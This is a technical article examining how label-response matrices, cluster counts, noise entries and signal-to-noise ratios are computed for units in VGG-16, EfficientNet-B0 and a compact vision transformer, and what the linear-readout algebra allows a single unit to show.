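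Averaging the fields preserves information that is lost by only counting which label wins, such as the fact that B receives nearly as much support as A. Tzach and colleagues first tried counting winners in VGG-16, trained on the ten labels of CIFAR-10. In layer 13, the last convolutional layer, each filter favored the same label for every input, because a filter's output is never negative after a ReLU and so the label with the largest weight always wins. Counting winners is only slightly more informative for a signed unit. In the five-label unit, A would win whenever the output is positive and E whenever it is negative. Rosner and colleagues nevertheless returned to counting winners for masked words in their language model, after silencing all but a chosen few units in the same way.

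Biases on the output labels can change which entries count as clusters or noise. Tzach and colleagues trained VGG-16 without these biases, because they can be much larger than the field from one filter and would hide it. Removing them didn't reduce accuracy. If the five-label head had a bias of 0.5 for label D, every entry in D's column would lie between 0.40 and 0.57. D would become a cluster, and four more entries would count as noise, even though the unit itself hadn't changed. Koresh and colleagues don't report whether their transformer heads had biases.

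Leaving out the biases has a drawback for signed units, since the matrix then depends on where zero lies, as the class selectivity index does. Adding 0.7 to every activation of the five-label unit, without changing the weights, brings the mean for E to zero and removes E from the matrix. Inputs with label D then send above-threshold fields to A and B, so the noise count rises from four to six.

The choice of images seems to matter less. Koresh and colleagues used validation images for the block outputs but training images for the units inside the attention heads. In layer 13 of VGG-16, Tzach and colleagues found almost identical cluster sizes and noise levels on training and test images, even though accuracy differed.

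### Grouping labels into clusters

A cluster is a set of labels in which every member, when it is the input label, produces an above-threshold field on every member's output, including its own. The supplement to the 2023 VGG-16 paper gives a rule for finding clusters:

- Go down the diagonal of the thresholded matrix to the first label whose own entry is 1. This label starts a cluster.
- Continue to the next label whose own entry is 1. Add it if its entries with all current members are 1 in both directions, and skip it otherwise.
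- At the end of the diagonal, start again with the labels that don't yet belong to a cluster, until none are left.

In the five-label matrix at threshold 0.3, A starts a cluster. B joins because the entries for A on B and for B on A are both above 0.3. C can't join or form a cluster alone because its own entry is only 0.20. E has no above-threshold entries with A or B and forms a cluster by itself. The clusters {A, B} and {E} account for five of the nine bold entries. The other four, which all involve C, are the unit's external noise.

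Requiring every pair to match is strict. *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (Tzach, Gross and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, uses a looser rule for a different table, of the words that a language model confuses with one another. A word joins a cluster if it has a mutual link with any one member. The names of the twelve months formed a cluster, and "can" joined them through its link to "may". Under the strict rule, "can" would need a link to every month.

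The strict rule's result can depend on the order of the labels. Suppose P, Q and R all match one another, while S matches only R. Starting from P gives the clusters {P, Q, R} and {S}, while starting from S gives {S, R} and {P, Q}. Tzach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention the same case. When they went through the labels in reverse order, the averages over all filters stayed the same, because very few filters were affected.

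This check was on convolutional filters, and those in layer 13 averaged only 1.5 noise entries. The order can change the clusters only if there are above-threshold entries between different clusters. The transformer's matrices have hundreds of noise entries, so their individual clusters may be less stable. However, the order does not affect the number of labels that belong to some cluster, because every label whose own entry is above the threshold ends up in exactly one cluster.

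### Signal, internal noise and external noise

A layer's matrices can be summarised by four averages: the number of clusters per matrix $N_c$, the cluster size $C_s$, the number of above-threshold diagonal entries, and the number $n$ of above-threshold entries outside all clusters. The number of diagonal entries is roughly $C_sN_c$. Let $N_M$ be the number of matrices and $N_l$ the number of labels. Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, defined three quantities for convolutional filters, and Koresh and colleagues used the same definitions for transformer units:

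$$\text{signal}=\frac{C_s N_c N_M}{N_l},\qquad \text{noise}_I=\frac{C_s-1}{N_l-1}\cdot\text{signal},\qquad \text{noise}_E=\frac{n\,N_M}{N_l^2}.$$

The signal is the number of matrices in which an average label belongs to a cluster. Internal noise comes from the other labels in those clusters, since a unit that responds alike to A and B can't tell them apart. It is the average number of times that any particular wrong label shares a cluster with the right one. External noise spreads the entries outside the clusters evenly over the whole matrix. The signal-to-noise ratio is

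$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}_I+\text{noise}_E}.$$

For the output of block 7 in CCT-7/3x1, Koresh and colleagues found an average of 4.9 clusters of 2.9 labels, 14.6 diagonal entries and 417.2 noise entries per matrix, at a threshold of 0.3. With 256 matrices and 100 labels, this gives:

| Quantity | Calculation | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 14.6 × 256 / 100 | 37.4 |
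| Internal noise | (2.9 − 1) / 99 × 37.4 | 0.73 |
| External noise | 417.2 × 256 / 10,000 | 10.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 37.4 / (0.73 + 10.6) | 3.28 |

For an image of an otter, about 37 of the 256 units send an above-threshold field to the otter output, and about 11 send one to any given wrong output.

The sum of the two kinds of noise is almost exactly the number of above-threshold entries off the diagonal, multiplied by $N_M/N_l^2$. The ratio therefore compares how often diagonal and off-diagonal entries exceed the threshold. In block 7, 14.6% of diagonal entries and about 4.5% of off-diagonal entries exceed it. The rule's grouping of labels has almost no effect on the ratio, since regrouping only moves entries from one kind of noise to the other. Above-threshold entries scattered at random would give a ratio of about 1, which serves as a baseline.

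Koresh and colleagues interpret a small cluster as narrowing the possible labels from 100 to the few in the cluster, provided that the noise is negligible. The noise is not negligible for a single unit in block 7, because the clusters in an average matrix contain roughly 40 entries and the noise entries outnumber them by about ten to one. A strong field from one unit to an output is therefore poor evidence that the image belongs to that output's cluster. The right label gains an advantage only when the fields from many units are summed.

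Even then, the ratio compares the right label with an average wrong label, but a classifier makes an error if any wrong label scores higher than the right one. If the noise for otter images falls mainly on seal and beaver, the average over 99 wrong labels hides this. Tzach and colleagues found uneven noise in layers 2 and 4 of VGG-16, where some filters had noise that filled nearly all of a few columns, so the same few outputs received strong fields from almost any input.

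The signal-to-noise ratio can differ widely between layers that support similar accuracy. When Meir and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, layers 10 and 13 both supported an accuracy of about 75%, but the average filter had 16 noise entries in layer 10 and 277 in layer 13. Calculated from their averages, the signal is about 32 times the external noise in layer 10 and about 5 times in layer 13. They also caution that when two architectures are compared, the one with the higher ratio isn't necessarily more accurate.

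### Choosing the threshold

The threshold decides what counts as a cluster in the first place. The five-label unit shows how much can change:

| Threshold | Clusters | Noise entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | {A, B, C} and {E} | 0 |
| 0.3 | {A, B} and {E} | 4 |
| 0.6 | {A, B} | 0 |
| 0.75 | {A} | 2 |
| 0.98 | {A} | 0 |

The noise count rises and falls because a label's own entry can be smaller than its entries with other labels. At a threshold of 0.15, the four fields between C and the pair A and B are part of a cluster. At 0.3, C's own entry is too low, so those fields become noise. They would appear in any sample of the same inputs, so "noise" here doesn't mean random variation.

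The usual threshold of 0.3 has an empirical basis. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, describe it as the cutoff between high and low values in a matrix. They report similar qualitative results for convolutional networks at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. In the 2023 paper, which tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, noise always decreased from layer to layer and each filter in layer 13 kept a single cluster at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6. For the transformer, Koresh and colleagues report that their results hold between 0.2 and 0.4.

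The trend is stable in that range, but the counts change. The average number of diagonal entries per matrix in block 7 is 14.6 at a threshold of 0.3, about 9.7 at 0.35 and 5.6 at 0.4. A statement such as "a unit in block 7 recognises about 15 labels" is therefore true only at a threshold of 0.3. The signal-to-noise ratio is steadier because the noise shrinks along with the signal. Between 0.3 and 0.35, the number of noise entries drops from 417 to 258, and the ratio rises only from 3.28 to about 3.6.

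At much higher thresholds the ratio stops being informative. Diagonal entries are usually among the largest in a matrix, so raising the threshold removes noise faster than signal. Clusters shrink towards a single label, the noise approaches zero, and the ratio grows without limit. The five-label unit already has this problem at 0.6, where it has no external noise but also no signal for C, D and E. Across a whole layer, some labels may lose nearly all their diagonal entries while the average remains high. Koresh and colleagues also found that the ratio no longer rose steadily from block to block at such thresholds.

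They therefore replaced the average signal with that of the label that appears least often on the diagonals. The resulting minimal ratio, $\mathrm{SNR}_{\min}$, can't be inflated by abandoning a label. It peaks at a threshold of about 0.3 in block 7 and about 0.15 in block 6, with some fluctuation because the matrices are finite. They ruled out thresholds at which it falls below 1.

These peaks complicate comparisons between blocks. A common threshold of 0.3 is close to the best value for block 7 but twice the best value for block 6, so it may exaggerate the improvement from block 6 to block 7. Giving each block its own threshold would avoid this, but then cluster sizes and noise counts would no longer be measured on the same scale. Koresh and colleagues leave separate thresholds to further research.

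Comparisons between papers have the same problem. In the language model BERT-6, Tzach and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 and found an average cluster size of 1.1 in the last block, compared with 2.9 in the last block of the image transformer at a threshold of 0.3. The difference in threshold may explain some of that gap. They also computed the ratio without internal noise, as $N_l$ times the number of diagonal entries divided by $n$, although the omission matters little when clusters are so small.

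The 2025 pruning paper used the most extreme threshold, 0.98, for the 4,096 units in each of two fully connected layers of VGG-16. At this threshold, units had on average one cluster, containing one label, and almost no noise, whereas at 0.6 the clusters were larger and there was more noise. The result at 0.98 follows largely from the threshold, because hardly anything except the maximum can exceed it. A unit gets one cluster of one label if its maximum lies on the diagonal, and usually no cluster otherwise. About 600 units in one layer and 1,000 in the other had no diagonal entry above the threshold. Such a threshold may be useful for deciding which connections to remove, but it can't show that a unit responds to only one label.

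The method also works for groups of units. In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) silenced everything except the 64 units of one attention head and thresholded the resulting matrix. They compared it with the average of the head's 64 single-unit matrices. At a threshold of 0.6, both methods assigned nearly the same labels to each head. The researchers caution that this agreement depends "critically on careful tuning of the threshold".

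Gross and colleagues also report a very large ratio, 277, for the last block at a threshold of 0.3. The ratio is high because each matrix has only about 12 noise entries. The signal is small, since a label appears on average in only 1.5 of the four matrices. They concede that spreading so few noise entries evenly over 10,000 positions is less informative.

### What the maximum and the averages hide

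Dividing by the largest entry gives every unit's matrix a maximum of 1, however strong its fields are. If one unit's fields are a hundred times as strong as another's but follow the same pattern, their matrices are identical and both count equally towards the signal. Meir and colleagues warn that their ratios "may be far from reality" because the maximum before division varied greatly between filters.

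To see how much this mattered, they recalculated the results for layer 10 of VGG-16, adding up the actual fields at the above-threshold positions instead of counting the positions:

| Layer 10 of VGG-16 | Signal | Total noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting entries | 26.95 | 1.3 | about 21 |
| Adding up fields | 301 | 9.7 | about 31 |

In that layer, counting understated the ratio by about a third but didn't change the conclusion. Koresh and colleagues made a narrower check on block 7 of the transformer and found that the cluster entries sent nearly the same total field to each of the 100 outputs, which suggests that no label has a large advantage. The check doesn't show whether the noise entries come from stronger or weaker units than the signal does. Inside the attention heads, they found some labels that had few diagonal entries but that a head still recognised well. They attribute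 these cases to noise entries, fields below the threshold, and the loss of relative strength in the division.

The threshold also removes negative evidence. In the five-label matrix, inputs with label E produce a field of −0.70 on output A, which helps the classifier reject A. Only four entries have a larger magnitude, yet step 7 sets this one to 0, as it does the field of −0.01 from D to itself. By the measures in the previous section, this unit separates E from the other labels better than it separates A. In the matrix, however, E is a minor cluster at a threshold of 0.3 and is absent at 0.6, because the rule compares E's field on its own output with the maximum, which belongs to A.

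Meir and colleagues point out that the fields are averaged over inputs, so an entry with a positive average can still be negative for a large fraction of them. With the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed for the five-label unit, 16% of inputs with label C make the unit negative and lower the score of A, although the average field from C to A is well above the threshold. About 8% of inputs with label E lower the score of E. Tzach and colleagues expect such fluctuations to cancel out over hundreds of filters. This is plausible for the whole layer's answer, but it doesn't make any single unit more reliable.

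Averaging a unit's values and then dividing by the largest entry can, in the worst case, give a misleading matrix. Unit C from the first section responds only to otters, but its positive and negative values cancel out, so with unlimited data all its average fields would be zero. With 100 images per label, the mean for otters would differ slightly from zero by chance. Dividing by the largest entry would scale this chance difference up to 1, and the unit's matrix would look as clear as any other. Checking the size of the maximum before division would reveal the problem, and Koresh and colleagues suggest pruning or retraining units whose maximum is relatively small. They also found a few units with many noise entries but almost nothing on the diagonal, and removing these didn't reduce accuracy.

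## What the mathematics of a linear readout allows one unit to show

If the head has no biases, all 10,000 entries of a unit's label-response matrix in CCT-7/3x1 come from 200 numbers: the unit's 100 class means and its 100 weights to the labels. The resulting limits on clusters and noise follow from the definitions by algebra, so they hold for both trained and untrained encoders.

### Every row has the same pattern

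With $\mu_i$ for the unit's class mean for label $i$ and $w_j$ for its weight to label $j$, the matrix before the division by its largest entry is

$$F_{ij}=\mu_i\,w_j .$$

A matrix of this form is an outer product and has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the list of weights. Otter images and clock images therefore produce the same pattern of average fields across the 100 outputs, and only its strength and sign can differ.

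An entry passes if $\mu_i w_j>t$, where $t$ is the threshold multiplied by the largest entry. If two input labels have positive means, every output label that passes for the one with the lower mean also passes for the one with the higher mean. Sorting the input labels by mean and the output labels by weight would gather all the passing entries into two staircases in opposite corners of the matrix, one where the mean and weight are both positive and one where both are negative.

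The classifier's answers don't fully determine this pattern. Adding the same constant to all of a unit's weights changes every score by the same amount, which changes the matrix but not the chosen label or the softmax probabilities. For example, if two labels have means of −1 and 1 and weights of −1 and 1, the matrix has two clusters of one label each. Adding 1 to both weights makes them 0 and 2, which leaves only one cluster. Koresh and colleagues trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, which pulls the sum of each unit's weights towards zero and removes most of this freedom. Subtracting each unit's average weight before computing the matrix would remove all of it.

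### How many clusters can be free of noise

An entry is positive only if the mean and the weight have the same sign. Labels whose own entries pass the threshold therefore form at most two groups, one with positive means and weights and the other with negative means and weights. Every entry between the two groups is the product of a positive and a negative number, so it can't pass. This is why {A, B} and {E} were separate in the five-label matrix.

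Within a group, such a clean separation is impossible. Suppose that labels $a$ and $b$ are in the same group and that both of their own entries exceed $t$. Then

$$F_{ab}F_{ba}=(\mu_a w_b)(\mu_b w_a)=(\mu_a w_a)(\mu_b w_b)=F_{aa}F_{bb}>t^2 .$$

Since $F_{ab}$ and $F_{ba}$ are both positive, at least one of them must exceed $t$. If both do, the two labels can share a cluster. If only one does, the clustering rule must separate them, and that entry counts as external noise.

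A matrix without external noise can therefore have at most two clusters, one from each group. If the unit's activations can't be negative, as after a ReLU, the matrix can have only one.

A case with two labels shows what a second cluster in the same group can mean. Suppose that a unit has a mean of 1 for otter and 0.4 for seal, and that its weights are 0.35 to otter and 1 to seal:

| Input label | Field on otter | Field on seal |
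|---|---|---|
| otter | **0.35** | **1.00** |
| seal | 0.14 | **0.40** |

At a threshold of 0.3, otter and seal form separate clusters, because 0.14 is too low to join them. The largest entry in the matrix, from otter images to the seal output, belongs to neither cluster and counts as noise. Saying that this unit recognises otters would be misleading, because on otter images it supports the seal output almost three times as strongly as the otter output. At a threshold of 0.1, the same four numbers would form one cluster with no noise.

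The two clusters arise because otter has the larger mean but the smaller weight. If the weights rank a group's labels in the same order as the means (ignoring signs), both off-diagonal entries for any two labels are at least as large as the smaller of their diagonal entries, so the whole group forms one cluster. Extra clusters in a group therefore reflect a mismatch between the two orders and aren't evidence that the unit responds to several distinct sets of labels.

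The same argument gives a minimum number of noise entries, because every pair of labels from different clusters in the same group adds at least one. Koresh and colleagues show a matrix from block 7 with clusters of 6, 8 and 2 labels. At least two of these clusters must be in the same group, so without biases the matrix has at least 6 × 2 = 12 noise entries. Matrices in that block average about five clusters, which is also impossible without noise.

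### Biases, several outputs and nonlinear heads

With a bias $b_j$ on each output, the entries become $F_{ij}=\mu_i w_j+b_j$, and the matrix can have rank two. Two labels can then be cleanly separated even if both have positive means. For example, let the fields on two outputs be $1-z$ and $z$, where $z$ is the unit's activation, and let the labels have means of 0.2 and 1, respectively. The diagonal entries are 0.8 and 1, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.2 and 0. A unit whose activation is never negative can therefore have two clusters without noise.

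A unit still cannot encode three clusters without noise. As the mean increases, the field on a given output either only rises or only falls. Suppose we pick one label from each of three clusters. If the field on the output of the label with the middle mean is above the threshold at that mean, it must also be above the threshold at the highest or the lowest of the three means, and that entry is noise. For clusters of 6, 8 and 2 labels, counting such triples gives a minimum of 12 noise entries, the same as without biases.

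Convolutional filters can have several outputs, one for each position in the image, and each output has its own weights to the labels. The average field is then a sum of products, and its rank can be as high as the number of outputs. In the VGG-16 network that Tzach and colleagues studied, each filter has four outputs in layer 10 but only one in layer 13. Four outputs allow at least four clusters without noise, since each output could respond to a different label. Tzach and colleagues remark that it appears difficult for a network to reduce noise while forming several clusters per filter. In layer 13, where each filter's single output is non-negative and the head has no biases, it is mathematically impossible to remove all the noise while keeping several clusters.

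If the head is nonlinear, the field on each output is a curve instead of a line, and the class means no longer determine the matrix. For example, Unit C from the first section is +1 or −1 for otters and 0 otherwise. A linear head gives it a matrix of zeros, but a head that squares the activation would give it a clear otter cluster.

### The chance level of the signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly the rate at which diagonal entries pass the threshold divided by the rate for off-diagonal entries, so its chance level is about 1. If a unit's weights are shuffled among the labels, every mean is still paired with every weight, so the largest entry and the total number of above-threshold entries stay the same. But the diagonal now contains random pairs of means and weights, which pass as often, on average, as any other pairs. A ratio above 1 therefore measures how well the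 head has matched its weights to the unit's class means. Researchers could compute this shuffled baseline for any layer without retraining.

Training creates such a match almost immediately. If a softmax classifier's weights start at zero and the labels are equally common, one step of gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss makes each weight proportional to

$$\mu_j-\bar\mu,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the unit's class means. Later steps adjust the weights to what the other units contribute. A new head can match its weights to the class means of an untrained encoder in the same way, so a ratio above 1 isn't evidence that the encoder has learned anything.

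Random numbers can also produce a long diagonal. Suppose a unit's 100 class means are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, and its weights equal its means. At a threshold of 0.3, about 14 diagonal entries pass on average, and the ratio is about 5. The labels that pass form one positive and one negative cluster, but nothing relates the labels within a cluster except the size of their means. Block 7's average of 14.6 diagonal entries therefore doesn't require any meaningful grouping of labels.

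The pair rule also sets an upper limit on the ratio. In a head without biases, a matrix with $K$ above-threshold diagonal entries has the least noise when the two groups are equal in size, which gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}\le\frac{4(N_l-1)}{K-2}.$$

For 15 diagonal entries and 100 labels, the limit is about 30. The ratio of 3.28 in block 7 is far below it, so the rank-one form alone can't account for most of the noise there.

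### Which labels one unit can choose

Average fields show which labels a unit supports, but a classifier has to choose one label for each input. When all other units are silent, the score of label $j$ is

$$s_j(z)=w_jz+b_j ,$$

which is a straight line in the activation $z$. The classifier chooses the label whose line is highest at that value of $z$. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), which studies units that output the maximum of several such functions, calls this maximum the upper envelope. A label whose line never reaches the upper envelope can't win for any activation.

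Consider four labels with these scores:

| Score | Weight | Bias | Where the label wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-z$ | −1 | 0 | $z<-0.5$ |
| $0.5$ | 0 | 0.5 | $-0.5<z<0.5$ |
| $z$ | 1 | 0 | $z>0.5$ |
| $0.5z$ | 0.5 | 0 | nowhere |

Three labels can win, but the fourth cannot, because its field is smaller than $z$ when the activation is positive and smaller than $-z$ when it is negative. Yet if inputs with the third and fourth labels both have a mean activation of 1, their average fields are 1 and 0.5. Both exceed a threshold of 0.3, so the two labels would share a cluster in a label-response matrix with that threshold, even though the unit alone could never lead the classifier to choose the fourth.

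Without the bias, the second label's score is always zero, so only $-z$ or $z$ can be the highest score. As with the five-label unit, a linear head without biases applied to one unit can predict only the labels with the largest and smallest weights. With 100 equally common labels, the classifier can then be right for at most 2% of inputs.

Adding more layers doesn't necessarily lift this restriction. The head that Rosner and colleagues used for masked words has two layers and no biases. If only a ReLU separated the layers, doubling a positive activation would double every score, so the top-scoring word would still depend only on the activation's sign. Their average of 3.7 correctly predicted words per unit suggests that the head contains some other nonlinear function, such as GELU.

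*On the Number of Linear Regions* shows that, with biases, all the lines can appear on the envelope, so every label can win at some activation of a single unit. For example, if label $j$ has weight $j$ and bias $-j^2/2$, it wins whenever the activation is closer to $j$ than to any other whole number. Rosner and colleagues point out that a single unit could in theory distinguish all 30,522 words of their vocabulary this way. The encoder would have to map the inputs for each word to the right narrow range of activations.

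Even then, each label can have the highest score on only one unbroken range of activations, because two straight lines cross at most once. Suppose Unit C feeds a linear head with biases. If the head outputs otter at both −1 and +1, it must also output otter at 0, the unit's value for images with any other label. The head can label half of the otters correctly without mislabelling other images, but it can't do this for all the otters, even though the unit's value identifies every one.

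### The convex hull for one or more units

Plotting each label as a point, with its weight on the horizontal axis and its bias on the vertical axis, makes it possible to count the labels that can win without checking every activation. The convex hull of these points is the shape a rubber band would form around them. *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations* (2018) states that the lines on the upper envelope correspond exactly to the corners on the upper side of this hull.

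The score $w_jz+b_j$ measures how far the point $(w_j,b_j)$ lies in the direction $(z,1)$. Changing $z$ tilts this direction left or right, but it always points upwards. A label can get the highest score only if its point is the furthest out in one of these directions.

In the example, the points are (−1, 0), (0, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The first three are corners of the upper hull. The fourth lies below the edge from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0), which has a height of 0.25 at a weight of 0.5. The fourth label would win somewhere if its bias were above 0.25.

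Random points provide a reference for how many labels can win. A formula in *On sequences of convex records in the plane* (Godrèche and Luck, 2024) gives an average of 8.3 corners for the hull of 64 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The upper and lower sides share the leftmost and rightmost corners, so the upper side has (8.3 + 2)/2, or about 5, corners. If only 5 of 64 equally common labels can win, the classifier's accuracy can't exceed about 8%. Stretching either axis doesn't change the number of corners, so the size of the biases relative to the weights doesn't matter as long as the biases aren't zero. Even with 30,522 random points, the upper side averages only about 8 corners.

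For $k$ units, each label is a point in $k+1$ dimensions, given by its $k$ weights and one bias. The labels that can win are again the corners of the hull that face upwards along the bias axis. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) proves that, apart from exceptional weights and biases, at least $k+1$ labels can win, or all of them if there are fewer than that. It also shows that for independent normal weights and biases, the expected number of labels that can win is at most a constant times $(\ln N_l)^{k/2}$ when the number of labels $N_l$ is large. This expected number therefore rises slowly with the number of labels but can rise quickly with the number of units.

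Without biases, the points have only $k$ dimensions, and the label at any corner of the hull can win, whichever way the corner faces. For one unit, the hull is a line segment, so only the two labels at its ends can win. For two units, the hull is a polygon, and the formula for random points gives about 8 possible winners among 64 labels.

As the readout uses more units, the number of labels that can win soon stops being a useful limit. An attention head in BERT-6 has 64 units, so all 64 FewRel labels can win for almost any weights and biases. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) expect that with 10,000 labels and random weights, every label can win beyond about 30 dimensions. They also searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that could never win and found them in only 13. Most of those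 tokens were rare or garbled pieces of text.

To test whether label $c$ can win, Grivas and colleagues look for activations $z$ that satisfy

$$(w_i-w_c)\cdot z+(b_i-b_c)<0$$

for every other label $i$, where $w_i$ and $z$ are now lists with one number per unit. If no such activations exist, the label is unreachable. They restrict each activation to between −100 and 100, because with biases some labels may win only in regions that the encoder never reaches. The hull count that Rosner and colleagues use for small groups of units has no such restriction, so it is an upper bound. In the four-line example it counts three labels, but if every input had an activation above 0.5, the classifier would choose the same label every time.

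## Measurements in image classifiers

Kanter's group measured convolutional networks before it measured transformers, and the earlier results provide a comparison for the transformer figures. Unless stated otherwise, the threshold is 0.3, and a layer's accuracy is the accuracy of a new head trained on that layer's output.

### Convolutional networks

In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Tzach and colleagues measured the five layers that end with max-pooling, a step that shrinks each filter's output map. The figures are averages over four trained networks.

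| Layer | Outputs per filter | Accuracy | Clusters per filter | Labels per cluster | Noise entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 72.5% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 64 | 85.2% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 18.3 |
| 7 | 16 | 93.1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 94% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 1 | 94% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Each filter in layer 13 had one cluster, usually of three labels, and the entries inside it outnumbered the noise by more than five to one. This is the clearest case in the group's work of a unit that picks out a small set of labels. The layer's design makes this result more likely, because a filter with one non-negative output and no biases can have only one noise-free cluster. Filters in layer 10, with four outputs each, averaged 3.2 clusters. But more outputs don't guarantee more clusters, since filters in layer 7 have sixteen outputs each and averaged only 1.3.

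Meir and colleagues then trained VGG-16 on 10, 20, 40, 60 and all 100 labels of CIFAR-100, and the two late layers behaved very differently. The percentages in the table give the noise as a share of all entries in the matrix.

| Labels | Accuracy (layer 10) | Layer 10: clusters × size | Layer 10: noise | Layer 13: clusters × size | Layer 13: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 1.8 × 1.6 | 4.9 (4.9%) | 1.0 × 2.2 | 3.3 (3.3%) |
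| 20 | 91% | 2.3 × 1.9 | 13.6 (3.4%) | 1.0 × 3.7 | 9.9 (2.5%) |
| 40 | 86% | 2.9 × 2.0 | 12.3 (0.8%) | 1.1 × 7.5 | 51.8 (3.2%) |
| 60 | 83% | 2.8 × 2.3 | 18.2 (0.5%) | 1.3 × 8.1 | 123.9 (3.4%) |
| 100 | 75% | 2.6 × 2.0 | 16.3 (0.2%) | 1.7 × 7.7 | 277.1 (2.8%) |

In layer 10, clusters stayed at about two labels and the share of noise fell by a factor of about thirty, while in layer 13, clusters grew to about eight labels and the share of noise hardly changed. The two layers still supported almost the same accuracy for every number of labels, so a classifier can work about as well with large, noisy clusters as with small, clean ones.

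EfficientNet-B0, a more accurate convolutional network, had small clusters. In its last stage, which has 1,280 filters, the average filter had 1.1 clusters of 1.6 labels when the network was trained on 10 labels, and 1.2 clusters of 3 labels when it was trained on 100. For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, the average filter had 3.5 clusters of 4.4 labels, with 1,058 noise entries. These make up about 0.1% of the matrix's million entries, compared with 0.3% for CIFAR-100. Meir and colleagues trained the ImageNet heads on only 40,000 images, or 40 per label, because they lacked the computing resources for the full training set.

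Stage 3, an early stage of the same network, has too few filters to cover all 1,000 labels. The clusters of its 24 filters had about 600 places for labels in total. About half the labels appeared in no cluster, and accuracy was 6.5%.

Meir and colleagues describe the steady decrease in noise towards the output as the mechanism behind successful deep learning. The decrease is steady partly because they measured layers at the end of a stage, where the network reduces the size of its maps. Tzach and colleagues had already found that noise rises again just after such a point, in layers 8 and 11 of VGG-16. In their 2025 pruning paper, Tzach and colleagues measured three successive places near the end of EfficientNet-B0 and found 119, 757 and 36 noise entries, while accuracy rose from 85% to 86% to 87%.

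The middle figure may result from where EfficientNet applies activation functions. No activation function follows the last convolution of a block, so the outputs there can be positive or negative. In the final stage, an activation function removes most negative values. The filters without an activation function averaged 3.7 clusters and those in the final stage averaged 1.3, a difference in the direction that the algebra of signed and non-negative units would predict. If so, the noise count depends on where in a block a researcher reads the units as well as on how much the network has learned.

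### The transformer, block by block

Koresh and colleagues measured the 256 units at the output of each block of CCT-7/3x1, trained on CIFAR-100.

| Block | Accuracy | Clusters per unit | Labels per cluster | Labels in clusters | Noise entries | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 517.5 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 57.6% | 3.4 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 475.4 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 411.9 | 2.13 |
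| 4 | 72.9% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 346.9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 76.7% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 318.5 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 79.7% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 299.5 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 81.1% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 417.2 | 3.28 |

Koresh and colleagues describe the rising ratio as the foundation of successful learning in vision transformers. Accuracy and the ratio both rise from the first block to the last, but in different places. Between blocks 3 and 6, accuracy climbs by 13 percentage points while the ratio stays between 2.12 and 2.25, dipping slightly at block 5. The ratio then jumps by almost half between blocks 6 and 7, while accuracy gains 1.4 points. The threshold may also account for part of this jump, because it suits block 7 much better than block 6.

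One reason the two can differ is that the ratio depends only on average fields. Suppose a block leaves a unit's class means unchanged but reduces the spread of values within each label. The labels become easier to tell apart and the head makes fewer errors, but the matrix may stay the same.

The average unit's number of labels in clusters and number of noise entries both decrease up to block 6. But in block 7, the average unit has twice as many labels in clusters as in block 6 and about 40% more noise entries. The improvement in this last step therefore comes from adding signal faster than noise.

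Koresh and colleagues' interpretation, that each unit picks out a small set of labels, holds only if the noise is negligible. The next table gives estimates of how many above-threshold entries in an average matrix lie inside clusters, calculated by multiplying the number of clusters by the square of their average size. The estimates are slightly low because the number of entries in a cluster grows with the square of its size, so using the average size undercounts the entries in large clusters.

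| Network and layer | Labels | Cluster entries | Noise entries | Share inside clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 10 | 8 | 1.5 | 85% |
| VGG-16, layer 10 | 100 | 10 | 16 | 39% |
| VGG-16, layer 13 | 100 | 101 | 277 | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B0, last stage | 100 | 11 | 32 | 25% |
| EfficientNet-B0, last stage | 1,000 | 68 | 1,058 | 6% |
| CCT-7/3x1, block 7 | 100 | 41 | 417 | 9% |

The reading fits the network in the first row, which Kanter's group measured first. A unit in block 7 of the transformer favours some labels over others, but calling it a detector for the labels in its clusters leaves out more than 90% of its strong average fields.

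### Different places within block 7

Counts taken at other places in a block differ greatly from those taken at its output. The ratios in the first three rows below come from applying Koresh and colleagues' formula to the averages they report.

| Place in block 7 | Units | Clusters per unit | Labels per cluster | Noise entries | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 256 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 137 | 3.0 |
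| After the projection | 256 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 367 | 2.8 |
| Feedforward hidden layer | 512 | 1.34 | 1.65 | 58 | 3.7 |
| Block output | 256 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 417 | 3.3 |

A unit in the feedforward hidden layer has about 2 labels in clusters, and a unit at the block output has about 15. Units with fewer labels also have less noise, in roughly the same proportion, so the ratio is similar in all four places. The skip connection accounts for part of the difference in labels and noise. When Koresh and colleagues left out its signal, the average unit at the block output fell from about 15 labels in clusters to 8, and from 417 noise entries to 326.

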